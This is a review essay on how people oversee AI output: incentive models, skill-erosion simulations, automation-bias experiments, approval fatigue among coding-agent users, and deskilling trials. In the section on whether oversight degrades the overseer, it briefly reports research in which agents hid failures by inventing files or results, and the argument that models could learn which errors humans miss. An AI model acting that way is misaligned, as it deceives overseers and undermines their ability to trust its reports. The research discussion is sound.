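A hypothetical lawyer can read a draft contract carefully, which takes effort she values at $100 and catches every error, or skim it and catch none. Her firm can't see which she did, so it pays a bonus for each contract that turns out to be correct. When one draft in ten contains an error, careful reading raises her chance of earning the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $1,000 to make the effort worthwhile. When one in a hundred does, it must be at least $10,000. The firm pays this bonus on every contract she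 reads carefully, even though 99% of the drafts were already correct.

Yin and colleagues show that with a fixed reward per correct output, expected pay must grow at least in inverse proportion to the error rate. More complex accuracy-based rules, such as a bonus for a run of error-free work, may slow this growth but can't stop it. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, a rational firm might delay adopting advanced AI, run it without oversight and accept the failures, or choose a less reliable system to keep people alert.

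The proof by Yin and colleagues requires that pay never falls below zero. Without that limit, a $10,000 fine for each missed error would motivate the lawyer just as well as the bonus, and it would cost the firm nothing as long as she kept reading the drafts. Professional liability works a little like this. But when only one draft in ten thousand is wrong, the fine would have to be $1 million, and few employees could pay it.

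Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If the firm plants a known mistake in 5% of drafts and pays $2,000 for each one the lawyer catches, careful reading earns her an average of $100 per draft, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. They designed the scheme to sustain effort, but in the fallback model it would also restore some of the failures that workers learn from. The firm has to know the correct answer in advance, which is easier when workers label images than when they negotiate contracts.

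### Better help, lower output

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows that better AI need not make up for weaker skill. In the paper's simplest model, a better tool lets people put in less effort without lowering output. An extended model has people move up and down between skill levels, with effort influencing how often they move up. Once the distribution of skill reaches a steady state, more AI assistance can reduce average productivity, and the shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

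This is possible even though AI helps everyone at a given level of skill. Say that novices produce 50 without AI and 55 with it, while experts produce 100 and 105. A workforce split evenly between the two averages 75 without AI. If years of AI use leave 80% of workers at novice level, the average with AI is 65. A one-month trial with the original workforce would have shown a gain of 5 for every worker. Whether the long-run loss occurs depends on how strongly extra assistance affects skill compared with how strongly it affects output, a difference that Aouad and colleagues call the semi-elasticity gap.

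They also find that improving a tool can reduce output even when people lose no skill. Suppose a tool fails as often as before but its good drafts improve. People respond by putting in less effort, so they have less of their own work to fall back on when the tool fails. Under some production functions, this loss is larger than the gain from better drafts. The result requires people to choose their effort before they know whether the tool has failed, which is plausible when an overseer is reading fluent text. A tool that reliably flagged its own failures would remove the problem.

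### The calculator objection

All these models would matter less if nobody needed the lost skill. Most people can't extract a square root by hand, for example, and don't need to. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. The paper leaves open whether generative AI will have the same effect.

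Caosun and Aral's model allows for harmless loss of skill. If the AI working alone produces more than the worker would at her full potential, full automation takes her skill to zero and still raises output. They suggest data entry and templated correspondence as examples. However, the model assumes that the AI never breaks down, so nobody has to take over from it. The argument that losing a skill is harmless is strongest where a tool is dependable and its mistakes are easy to spot without that skill. A pupil who doesn't know long division can still notice by estimating that a calculator's answer is ten times too large. The lawyer has no comparable shortcut for spotting a missing exception on page nineteen.

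Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a formal account of why calculators could be safe and AI dangerous. H is human capability and D is the share of work people delegate, both between 0 and 1:

change in H = r × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − f × H × D

People learn at rate r on the work they still do and forget at rate f on the work they delegate. Delegation grows when the AI is more capable than the person, and grows faster when other people delegate too. As people lose skill, they therefore delegate more, which lowers their skill further.

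In Park and colleagues' simulations, human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80. It drops to 0.59 when AI capability reaches 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and under 0.05 at 0.95. They put the threshold for this drop at about 0.85 for a tool that can do 70% of the tasks in a profession. The threshold is lower for tools with a wider scope, whereas a tool that only does arithmetic leaves people plenty to practise. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more capability than the baseline simulation.

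The abrupt fall depends on people delegating more as the tool improves, with nobody choosing to stay in practice. It also depends on random variation between simulated individuals. Without that variation, the equations produce no abrupt fall at 0.85, and the state of full human capability becomes unstable only when the AI reaches 1.

Park and colleagues describe full dependency as almost irreversible, because learning in their model requires existing capability. They put the recovery time at about a hundred times the ordinary learning time, 1/r. But relearning accelerates as capability returns. Under their equation, a person who stops delegating altogether goes from zero to half of full capability in less than five times 1/r. People in the model stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating.

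The danger has the same source in related models. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, find that skill settles at a single level when delegation is fixed. When people delegate more because AI-assisted work appears to go better, small differences in initial skill or reliance can lead to very different outcomes, and a more capable AI can widen the range of starting points that end in low skill. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), preserving enough practice during AI-assisted work eliminates the split between high-skill and low-skill outcomes. This result again depends on whether overseeing AI counts as practice. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), erosion affects whether a population can go back after adopting AI, but not the point at which it starts to adopt. Until the tool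 is removed, a recent adopter can behave identically to someone who lost her skill years ago.

### AI checking AI

As human verification becomes more expensive, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to try having a second AI check the first one's work, which is cheap. They argue that this may not make up for lost human skill, because a checker built and trained like the drafter is likely to miss the same errors. Firms will then deploy more work that they count as verified while its real quality declines.

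A second AI that checks the first one's drafts catches fewer errors if the two share blind spots. For example, if 5% of drafts contain an error and an independent checker misses a tenth of those, 0.5% of drafts go out with an error. If the checker shares half of the drafter's blind spots, and so misses half the errors plus a tenth of the rest, the figure is 2.75%. That is still lower than the 5% without a checker, but more than five times the rate with an independent one.

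A firm will compare that 2.75% with what the people it could employ instead would let through. A tired lawyer who catches half the errors lets through 2.5%, only slightly less. Her mistakes may also overlap with the AI's if she learned her trade from AI drafts or tends to trust what she reads. Correlated errors therefore weaken the case for AI checkers but don't show that human checkers are better.

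Catalini and colleagues assume that the correlation penalty is far greater than one. Using differently trained models could reduce it, and in some fields an outside test removes most of the difficulty of checking the work. They cite mathematical proofs, which people can verify without understanding how the AI found them. A contract has no equivalent of a proof checker, and a court may not test its liability clause for years.

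### Which numbers come from data

The modellers chose most of these numbers for illustration. Catalini and colleagues assume values for the weight of practice, the rate at which expertise fades and the value of simulation. Caosun and Aral assume the productivity effects, the learning rate and the time horizons. *Managing the Human Fallback* assumes the learning and forgetting rates in its figures. The theorems of Yin and colleagues and of Aouad and colleagues assume only general relationships, such as each extra unit of effort catching fewer additional errors, so they show that a paradox can occur, but not how large it is likely to be.

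Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates in four fields, each from a single observation: 4.7% per session from a tutoring trial, 2% per week from a colonoscopy study, 1% per month from research on satellite navigation and 0.2% per month from airline pilots. Adjusting one number can always make the model fit one observation, as they acknowledge, so these fits don't test the model. The pilots' rate is especially rough because Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate among pilots on a task as a 38% fall in average capability.

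Their larger test uses 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries in the international PISA school tests between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. Their model, with three fitted parameters, accounts for about 95% of the variation in scores. Fitting a separate straight line to each country matches the scores more closely but needs 30 parameters. The average score across OECD countries fell from 500 to 472 over the period, which is too gradual to test for a sudden collapse. Schools also changed in many ways besides getting the internet.

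Park and colleagues assume the remaining inputs, including the 70% scope, the strength of social pressure and the 0.01 parameter that governs relearning from nothing. They measure AI capability by comparing exam and coding scores with those of human experts, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023. By that measure, AI passed the threshold more than three years ago, so the collapse should already be visible wherever people can delegate freely. Exam scores may greatly overstate how much of a job a model could do in 2023, but if so, they can't be used to locate the threshold.

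## Experiments on how well people catch AI errors

The economic models rely on an assumption about how often an overseer catches mistakes. Researchers can measure this rate by planting known errors in AI output and asking people with relevant skills to check the output. In several of these experiments, people missed more than half of the errors, but the results vary widely with the checker and the kind of error.

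### Errors that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* reports an experiment in which 36 people who could program in Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but broke a requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 defects that passed the check and had results available.

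Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Fix rates varied even more by defect than by skill level. Participants fixed one defect in 8% of attempts and another in 75%, so a different set of defects could easily have produced an average fix rate of 20% or 60%.

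In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed one, presumably because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured diligence by keystrokes would therefore rate the participants who missed defects as more diligent.

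Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) did slightly better when they checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. This pattern is fairly reassuring for ratings, where the largest errors are also the most important, but less so for contracts, where a missing exception may change only a few words and still cost the client millions.

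### Automation bias

People may overlook an error because they don't know enough to see it, whereas automation bias leads people to miss errors they could have recognised.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so for 82% and 46%. Correct suggestions helped, which explains part of each gap, so the gaps overstate how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy compared with reading alone.

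Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's leading diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 91% in the group with error-free recommendations.

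Those averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the planted errors lowered accuracy on those cases by about 29 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians who got flawed advice did worse than physicians working alone.

Shaw and Nave (2026) did include such a group, though their participants were not professionals. The study used puzzles with an appealing wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten. Of 359 people in a university laboratory, a third worked alone and the rest could ask a chatbot. The researchers had set the chatbot to give, at random, either the right answer or the appealing wrong one.

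People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident overall (77% against 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer without evaluating it. Many of these people could still have solved the puzzles themselves.

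People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. That figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because people tend to give those wrong answers anyway. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm, but it probably understates the effect of consulting the chatbot, because participants did so on only about half of the puzzles.

A trial of an AI for examining lung tissue found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, and accuracy rose overall. Readers probably didn't catch the AI's error in all of the other 108, since a wrong prediction does no harm if the reader would have been wrong anyway. But the trial shows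 that automation bias may do little harm when the AI is rarely wrong.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees, whether it comes from an AI or a colleague. Telling a lawyer that her drafting tool is unreliable might reduce automation bias, but she would still find it hard to imagine a contract organised differently from the one on her screen. Most experiments on AI advice mix the two effects, because participants see the advice before they decide.

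Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers record their own view before they see the AI's. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public identified what they saw before receiving AI advice. The cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time, and the public did so 9.0% of the time. These rates are far below those in the puzzle experiments, but the tasks were very different. Everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show how much the order helped.

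Committing first may also make people too slow to change their minds. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised a bad AI rating but rarely revised their own ratings. They adopted the AI's rating in only 16% of the cases where it was right, though some of them will have agreed with it already.

The time this takes depends on how much the overseer commits to beforehand. A lawyer could spend five minutes listing the protections her client needs before she opens the draft, and that list might well have included the exception for data breaches. If she wrote every clause herself first, she would not need the draft.

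### When errors are rare

Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 documents, 1% of them contain an error, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. She finds six of the ten errors and misses four, which cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.4%. She reads about 167 documents for each error she finds. The table shows how these figures change with the tool's error rate if she always catches 60% of errors and checks 20 documents a day.

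| Tool's error rate | Errors per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Documents read per error found | Working days between finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 17 | Under 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 167 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1,667 | 83 |

At a 1% error rate, she practises finding and fixing an error about once every eight working days. If she raises no false alarms, she approves 994 documents, 990 of which are correct. She may never learn that the other four contain errors. If she objects to 10% of correct documents, as the education experts did, she raises 99 false alarms along with the six errors she catches, and her colleagues may start to ignore her.

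She probably would not still catch 60% when errors are this rare. Bainbridge's argument about vigilance suggests that she would catch fewer, but there is little evidence from people checking generative AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. If alertness really fades after a single good output, a reviewer who sees a hundred good documents between errors is unlikely to stay alert. However, the 1 of 11 result comes from only six people, and participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one.

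*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes an older experiment by Dell'Acqua on whether a better AI makes people less attentive. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and choose applicants with strong mathematical ability, which he knew from the applicants' scores in an international test. The recruiters worked with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and they knew which they had.

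Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 30 seconds on each application, while those with the 85% tool spent about 19. This supports the idea that people put in less effort when they have a better tool. The evidence that they also make worse decisions is weaker. Recruiters with the worse tool were right 75.4% of the time and those with the better tool 74.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was larger, and borderline statistically significant, on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were.

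The 85% tool alone would also have scored about ten percentage points higher than the recruiters who used it, who followed its advice only about three-quarters of the time. On these numbers, they relied on the tool too little, although Dell'Acqua interprets the result as people relying too much on a good AI.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests an overseer has to answer, so it can set in even when errors are common. A coding agent may ask permission many times in one task to run a command, read a file or install a program. Some of these actions can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so a developer who carefully reviews the code afterwards will not see them.

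In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not. Knowing about such problems may do little to make developers more careful, or developers who approve actions freely may run into more problems. Most respondents said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding.

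The survey relies on developers' own accounts and can't distinguish fatigue from good judgment, since a request to read a harmless file may not need close attention. Researchers could test this directly by planting dangerous requests early and late in a long session and comparing how many of each the developers refuse.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these mechanisms into one argument. A user who can't keep up with an agent falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. She also gets less practice at gathering evidence and weighing alternatives. As her skills fade, she gets worse at judging the agent's output and relies even more on shortcuts.

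Experiments support the claim about shortcuts, since programmers handed over defective code that had passed its tests even though the instructions had warned them about this. They also give some support to the claim that less skilled overseers catch fewer errors, as the inexperienced radiologists and beginner programmers did. But these experiments compared different people at one time, and none followed people as they lost skill to see whether they became worse at checking. Experiments that take the AI away and measure unaided performance can test whether AI use causes that loss of skill.

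In *Looks Fine to Me*, by contrast, participants got better at overseeing an agent by overseeing one. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. No comparison group went without these results, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks. Reviewers at work seldom get a list of what they missed, and such feedback may determine whether the job improves or weakens their skills.

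The improvement gives some support to the objection, discussed by Mitchell and colleagues, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise one step in a plan that is still running. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt in time.

The most speculative part of the argument is the loop described earlier, in which careless approvals become training signals. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever a company trains a system to win approval but wants work that someone has checked well. Mitchell and colleagues add that a model could learn which failures people often miss, and they cite research in which agents hid their failures by inventing files or results.

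Developers train models on human feedback, and people approve faulty work, but the full loop is still an inference. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a way to break the loop by auditing approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight was.

### Aids to checking

Money and feedback made people more careful in the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, which had 450 online participants. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When people in this group consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback.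 Employers can give such feedback only where somebody knows the right answer, as with planted errors.

Removing time pressure may do little to stop people from following wrong AI advice. In a second experiment with 485 people, a 30-second limit made participants less accurate, but they followed wrong advice about as often as those without a limit (72% with the limit, 75% without).

Warnings attached to particular outputs look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained planted serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three different AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (margin of error 1.4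 to 13.9). A traffic light takes almost no time to read, but if the other models also miss the error, a green light could make a physician less careful than no light.

An AI can also withhold its prediction when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall but led clinicians to miss more conditions that patients had (false negatives).

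Lawyers could use AI to find invented citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave five models excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors when it worked as an agent, taking 15 steps per excerpt on average. Its overall score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Newer models may do better. A lawyer would still have to look up every flagged citation, but that is less work than looking up all of them.

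More careful checking usually takes longer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time went into the repair. If five more minutes per document raised the catch rate in the 1,000-document example from 60% to 90%, the reviewer would spend another 83 hours to catch three more errors, or about 28 hours for each. That would be far too long to spend on a spelling mistake but easily justified for an error in a liability clause worth millions.

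### Stakes, accountability and habit

Laboratory tasks can exaggerate automation bias when participants have no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence or none. The radiologists and physicians described above were experts on familiar tasks and still made many more mistakes when the advice was wrong, but they knew that no patient would suffer.

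High stakes and personal accountability don't guarantee careful checking. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year even though courts punish the people responsible, some of whom had no lawyer. The count leaves out filings in which somebody caught the fabrication in time, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

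Habit is harder to study in a laboratory. The physicians in Pakistan worked for only 75 minutes and the recruiters for about an hour. At an error rate of 1%, someone who checks six cases has about a 6% chance of seeing an error, so researchers plant errors in a third or half of the cases to have something to measure. Participants therefore encounter errors far more often than most reviewers do at work, which may keep them unusually alert. Over several months, a reviewer might stop paying attention, but she might also learn where a particular tool tends to go wrong.

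## Experiments on performance after AI is taken away

Researchers let some participants work with AI and others without it, then test everyone without it to see whether using AI changes what people can do alone. The results vary widely. Programmers who learned a new library with AI understood it less well afterwards, while experienced patent lawyers who used AI for three months became better at reviewing drafts on their own.

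Most of these trials bear on the idea, from the psychology of learning, that producing an answer builds memory and judgement in a way that reading one does not. A lawyer who writes a liability clause has to recall what can go wrong, choose a wording and fix it when it fails. She can read a finished clause without doing any of this. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) connects the idea to research on "desirable difficulties", in which practice that felt harder often produced more durable learning. People can therefore do better work during practice and still learn less from it.

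Many of the trials report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between people. A gain of 0.2 would move an average participant to about the 58th percentile, and a gain of 0.5 to about the 69th.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well software engineers learned Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, the 52 participants were mostly junior and used Python regularly but did not know Trio. They had 35 minutes to write two features, and half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

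The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on debugging (working out why code fails), which is much of what people who oversee AI-written code have to do. Participants without AI ran into more errors, including errors with the concepts the quiz covered. Shen and Tamkin suspect resolving those errors taught these participants to debug.

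Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in six ways.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
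| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to debug or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the other twelve averaged about 33%. On these figures, the whole loss came from half of the AI users. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more able or curious ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The groups are also tiny. The two people who scored 86% came closest to careful oversight, since they let the AI write the code and then questioned it, but two people are too few to show that questioning a draft teaches as much as writing one.

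Engineer's Codex, a software blog, objects that the quiz tested skills the group without AI had practised more and left out code writing, which AI helps with most. This objection matters little for oversight, which depends on reading and debugging code. The blog's more serious objection is that the trial measured what people absorbed from a 35-minute tutorial. A quiz taken minutes later can't show who would understand Trio better after using it for a year.

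### Giving up sooner

Reluctance to try can also lower unaided performance. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online trials of about 15 minutes each. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar that could give them the correct solution to each problem. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone attempted the same three problems alone. The last column of the table below shows the share of problems that participants neither solved nor skipped.

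| Trial | Group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, 305 people | Had AI earlier | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Never had AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions with a pretest, 585 people | Had AI earlier | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Never had AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading comprehension, 168 people | Had AI earlier | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Never had AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

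The differences in problems solved were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. The first is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the remaining comparison group was stronger. The second trial used an unaided pretest instead, and the effect was less than half as large.

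In all three trials, about half of the shortfall came from skipping problems and half from wrong answers. Adults are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes, so the skipping probably reflects motivation more than lost ability. Liu and colleagues suggest that when AI finishes tasks in seconds, people start to expect tasks to be quick, and working alone then feels harder. Participants also earned the same whether or not they solved anything, whereas a lawyer who skips a liability clause could face consequences. The second trial's difference in skipping could be due to chance. The test also came immediately, so nobody knows whether the reluctance lasts even an hour.

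### Hints and answers

After the second fractions trial, participants with AI reported how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% in the group that never had AI. Because participants chose how to use the AI, the type of help they asked for may not explain the difference in their scores.

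But the remaining 12%, who had the AI and reported not using it, solved 89%. Neither they nor the comparison group had relied on AI, so the 12-point difference probably reflects the kind of people who choose not to use an available assistant. The groups had scored about equally on the pretest, but its three easy problems may not have revealed differences in ability or motivation. Those differences could also explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

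Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning the kind of help that about a thousand high-school mathematics students received. According to Fan, students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, then 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. Other students used a version that gave hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better in practice, but their exam results were not detectably different from those of students who had practiced without AI. This is much stronger evidence that a tool's design affects what people learn from it, although the hints only prevented a loss.

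In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 US adults with degrees solve puzzles about putting six objects in order. For 20 minutes, two groups could see where one object belonged by giving up a fraction of a point, which was smaller for one group than the other, while a third group had no help. On later puzzles without help, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the group that had been offered help for the smaller deduction took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had had no help. About 40% of the people offered help never used it, which may have diluted the effect.

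Once Wu and colleagues accounted for starting ability and independent effort, the share of time people spent working alone before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked did not. A lawyer who attempts a clause before looking at the AI's version might therefore learn more than one who consults the AI equally often but looks first. Participants again chose how long to try alone, so the finding is only a correlation.

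Fan also describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026) that reversed the usual roles in oversight. An AI evaluated and guided 968 participants as they practised empathic communication, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Employers could train junior lawyers similarly, by having them write clauses for an AI to criticise, though the method may not work as well for contract drafting as it does for conversation.

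### Trials that found gains or no difference

Some people learn more with an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test without it right afterward and 0.21 higher a week later, when they also wrote better essays without AI.

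The time limit may explain much of this. Both groups spent the same amount of time on the task, but students with AI spent more of it reading and searching. At work, an employer is more likely to fill the time saved with another contract. Students who had AI write for them had no advantage in their unaided essays a week later, but they made up only 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people. By contrast, in a 2025 trial by Barcaui with 120 participants, those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the comparison group on a surprise test 45 days later.

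*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,174 Argentine adults on a task closer to office work. Participants diagnosed a business problem from several documents and wrote to their boss about it. The whole experiment took about 20 minutes. Less educated participants did 1.24 standard deviations better with AI. When they answered questions about the same problem without AI, they were still 0.17 standard deviations ahead of similar people who had never had it. More educated participants showed no clear gain or loss. These questions tested whether people understood and remembered the case, not whether they could solve another one.

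In a trial with about 100 law students, those who had used AI to synthesise legal materials later wrote a better analysis without it, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. This result is also ambiguous, because the students may have learned more law from the AI or just started the analysis with a better synthesis.

Evidence from working professionals is less encouraging about learning, but it doesn't show harm either. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues had management consultants attempt 90-minute data science tasks outside their training. Consultants with GPT-4 beat those with ordinary web resources by 17 to 49 percentage points, depending on the task. Afterwards, they were no better at answering technical questions without GPT-4, and they were worse than the others at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve.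 This is worrying for oversight because a person who misjudges where a system fails may check the wrong parts of its work.

### Patent lawyers after three months

The trial closest to the case of the lawyer correcting contracts is by Autor and six Google researchers. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that they followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months, and that 91 completed the full study. The plan in Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025) was to give one group an AI tool for its daily work and training in how to use it. Independent raters scored test tasks without knowing who had the tool.

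An AI tool improved lawyers' drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. At the end, all the lawyers reviewed and corrected patent drafts without AI. Those who had used AI did 0.32 standard deviations better on this unaided task, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). The gain was 0.45 for lawyers with at least seven years' experience, but junior lawyers had no average gain, even though the tool had helped them most while they had it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that AI use increased both the number of juniors with high scores and the number with low scores. Autor warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence" in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026) for *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

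The result for juniors is much less certain than these summaries suggest. A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that 24 juniors took the unaided test, only seven of whom had worked without AI. A simple comparison of the other 17 with these seven has a margin of error of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a gain as large as the seniors'. Seven people are also too few to show how widely juniors' scores would have varied without AI.

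The seniors' gain is good evidence against the view that AI use always erodes expertise within months. The unaided task was to find and correct faults in a draft, a skill that oversight requires. The seniors may have improved because they spent their days practising this on AI drafts, but the training or the examples in the AI's drafts could also explain the gain. A lawyer could also become better at reviewing while getting worse at writing from a blank page. Google supplied the tool, paid for the trial and gave patent work to the participating firms, so an independent replication would be useful.

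### Gaining a skill and keeping one

The programmers, students and consultants were all learning something new, so their results are evidence about the risk of never acquiring a skill (never-skilling). The results may not apply to a lawyer who has drafted contracts for twenty years, who risks losing a skill she already has (deskilling).

Short trials are poor at measuring deskilling. If an expert who stopped drafting lost 1% of her skill a month, she would have lost about 3% after three months, almost certainly too little to detect in a trial with 91 people. After five years she would have lost about 45%. The adults in the fractions trials already had the skill, but a quarter of an hour is far too short to test forgetting. Longer-term evidence on experts, such as the fall in endoscopists' unaided detection of growths after AI arrived, comes mostly from observational studies, where other changes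 may explain the results.

These trials also compare using AI with not using it, so the effect of checking its work remains unknown. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study lasting several weeks in which AI immediately improved people's accuracy, but their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve between sessions. Its participants received help with their own judgements rather than checking work that an AI had produced.

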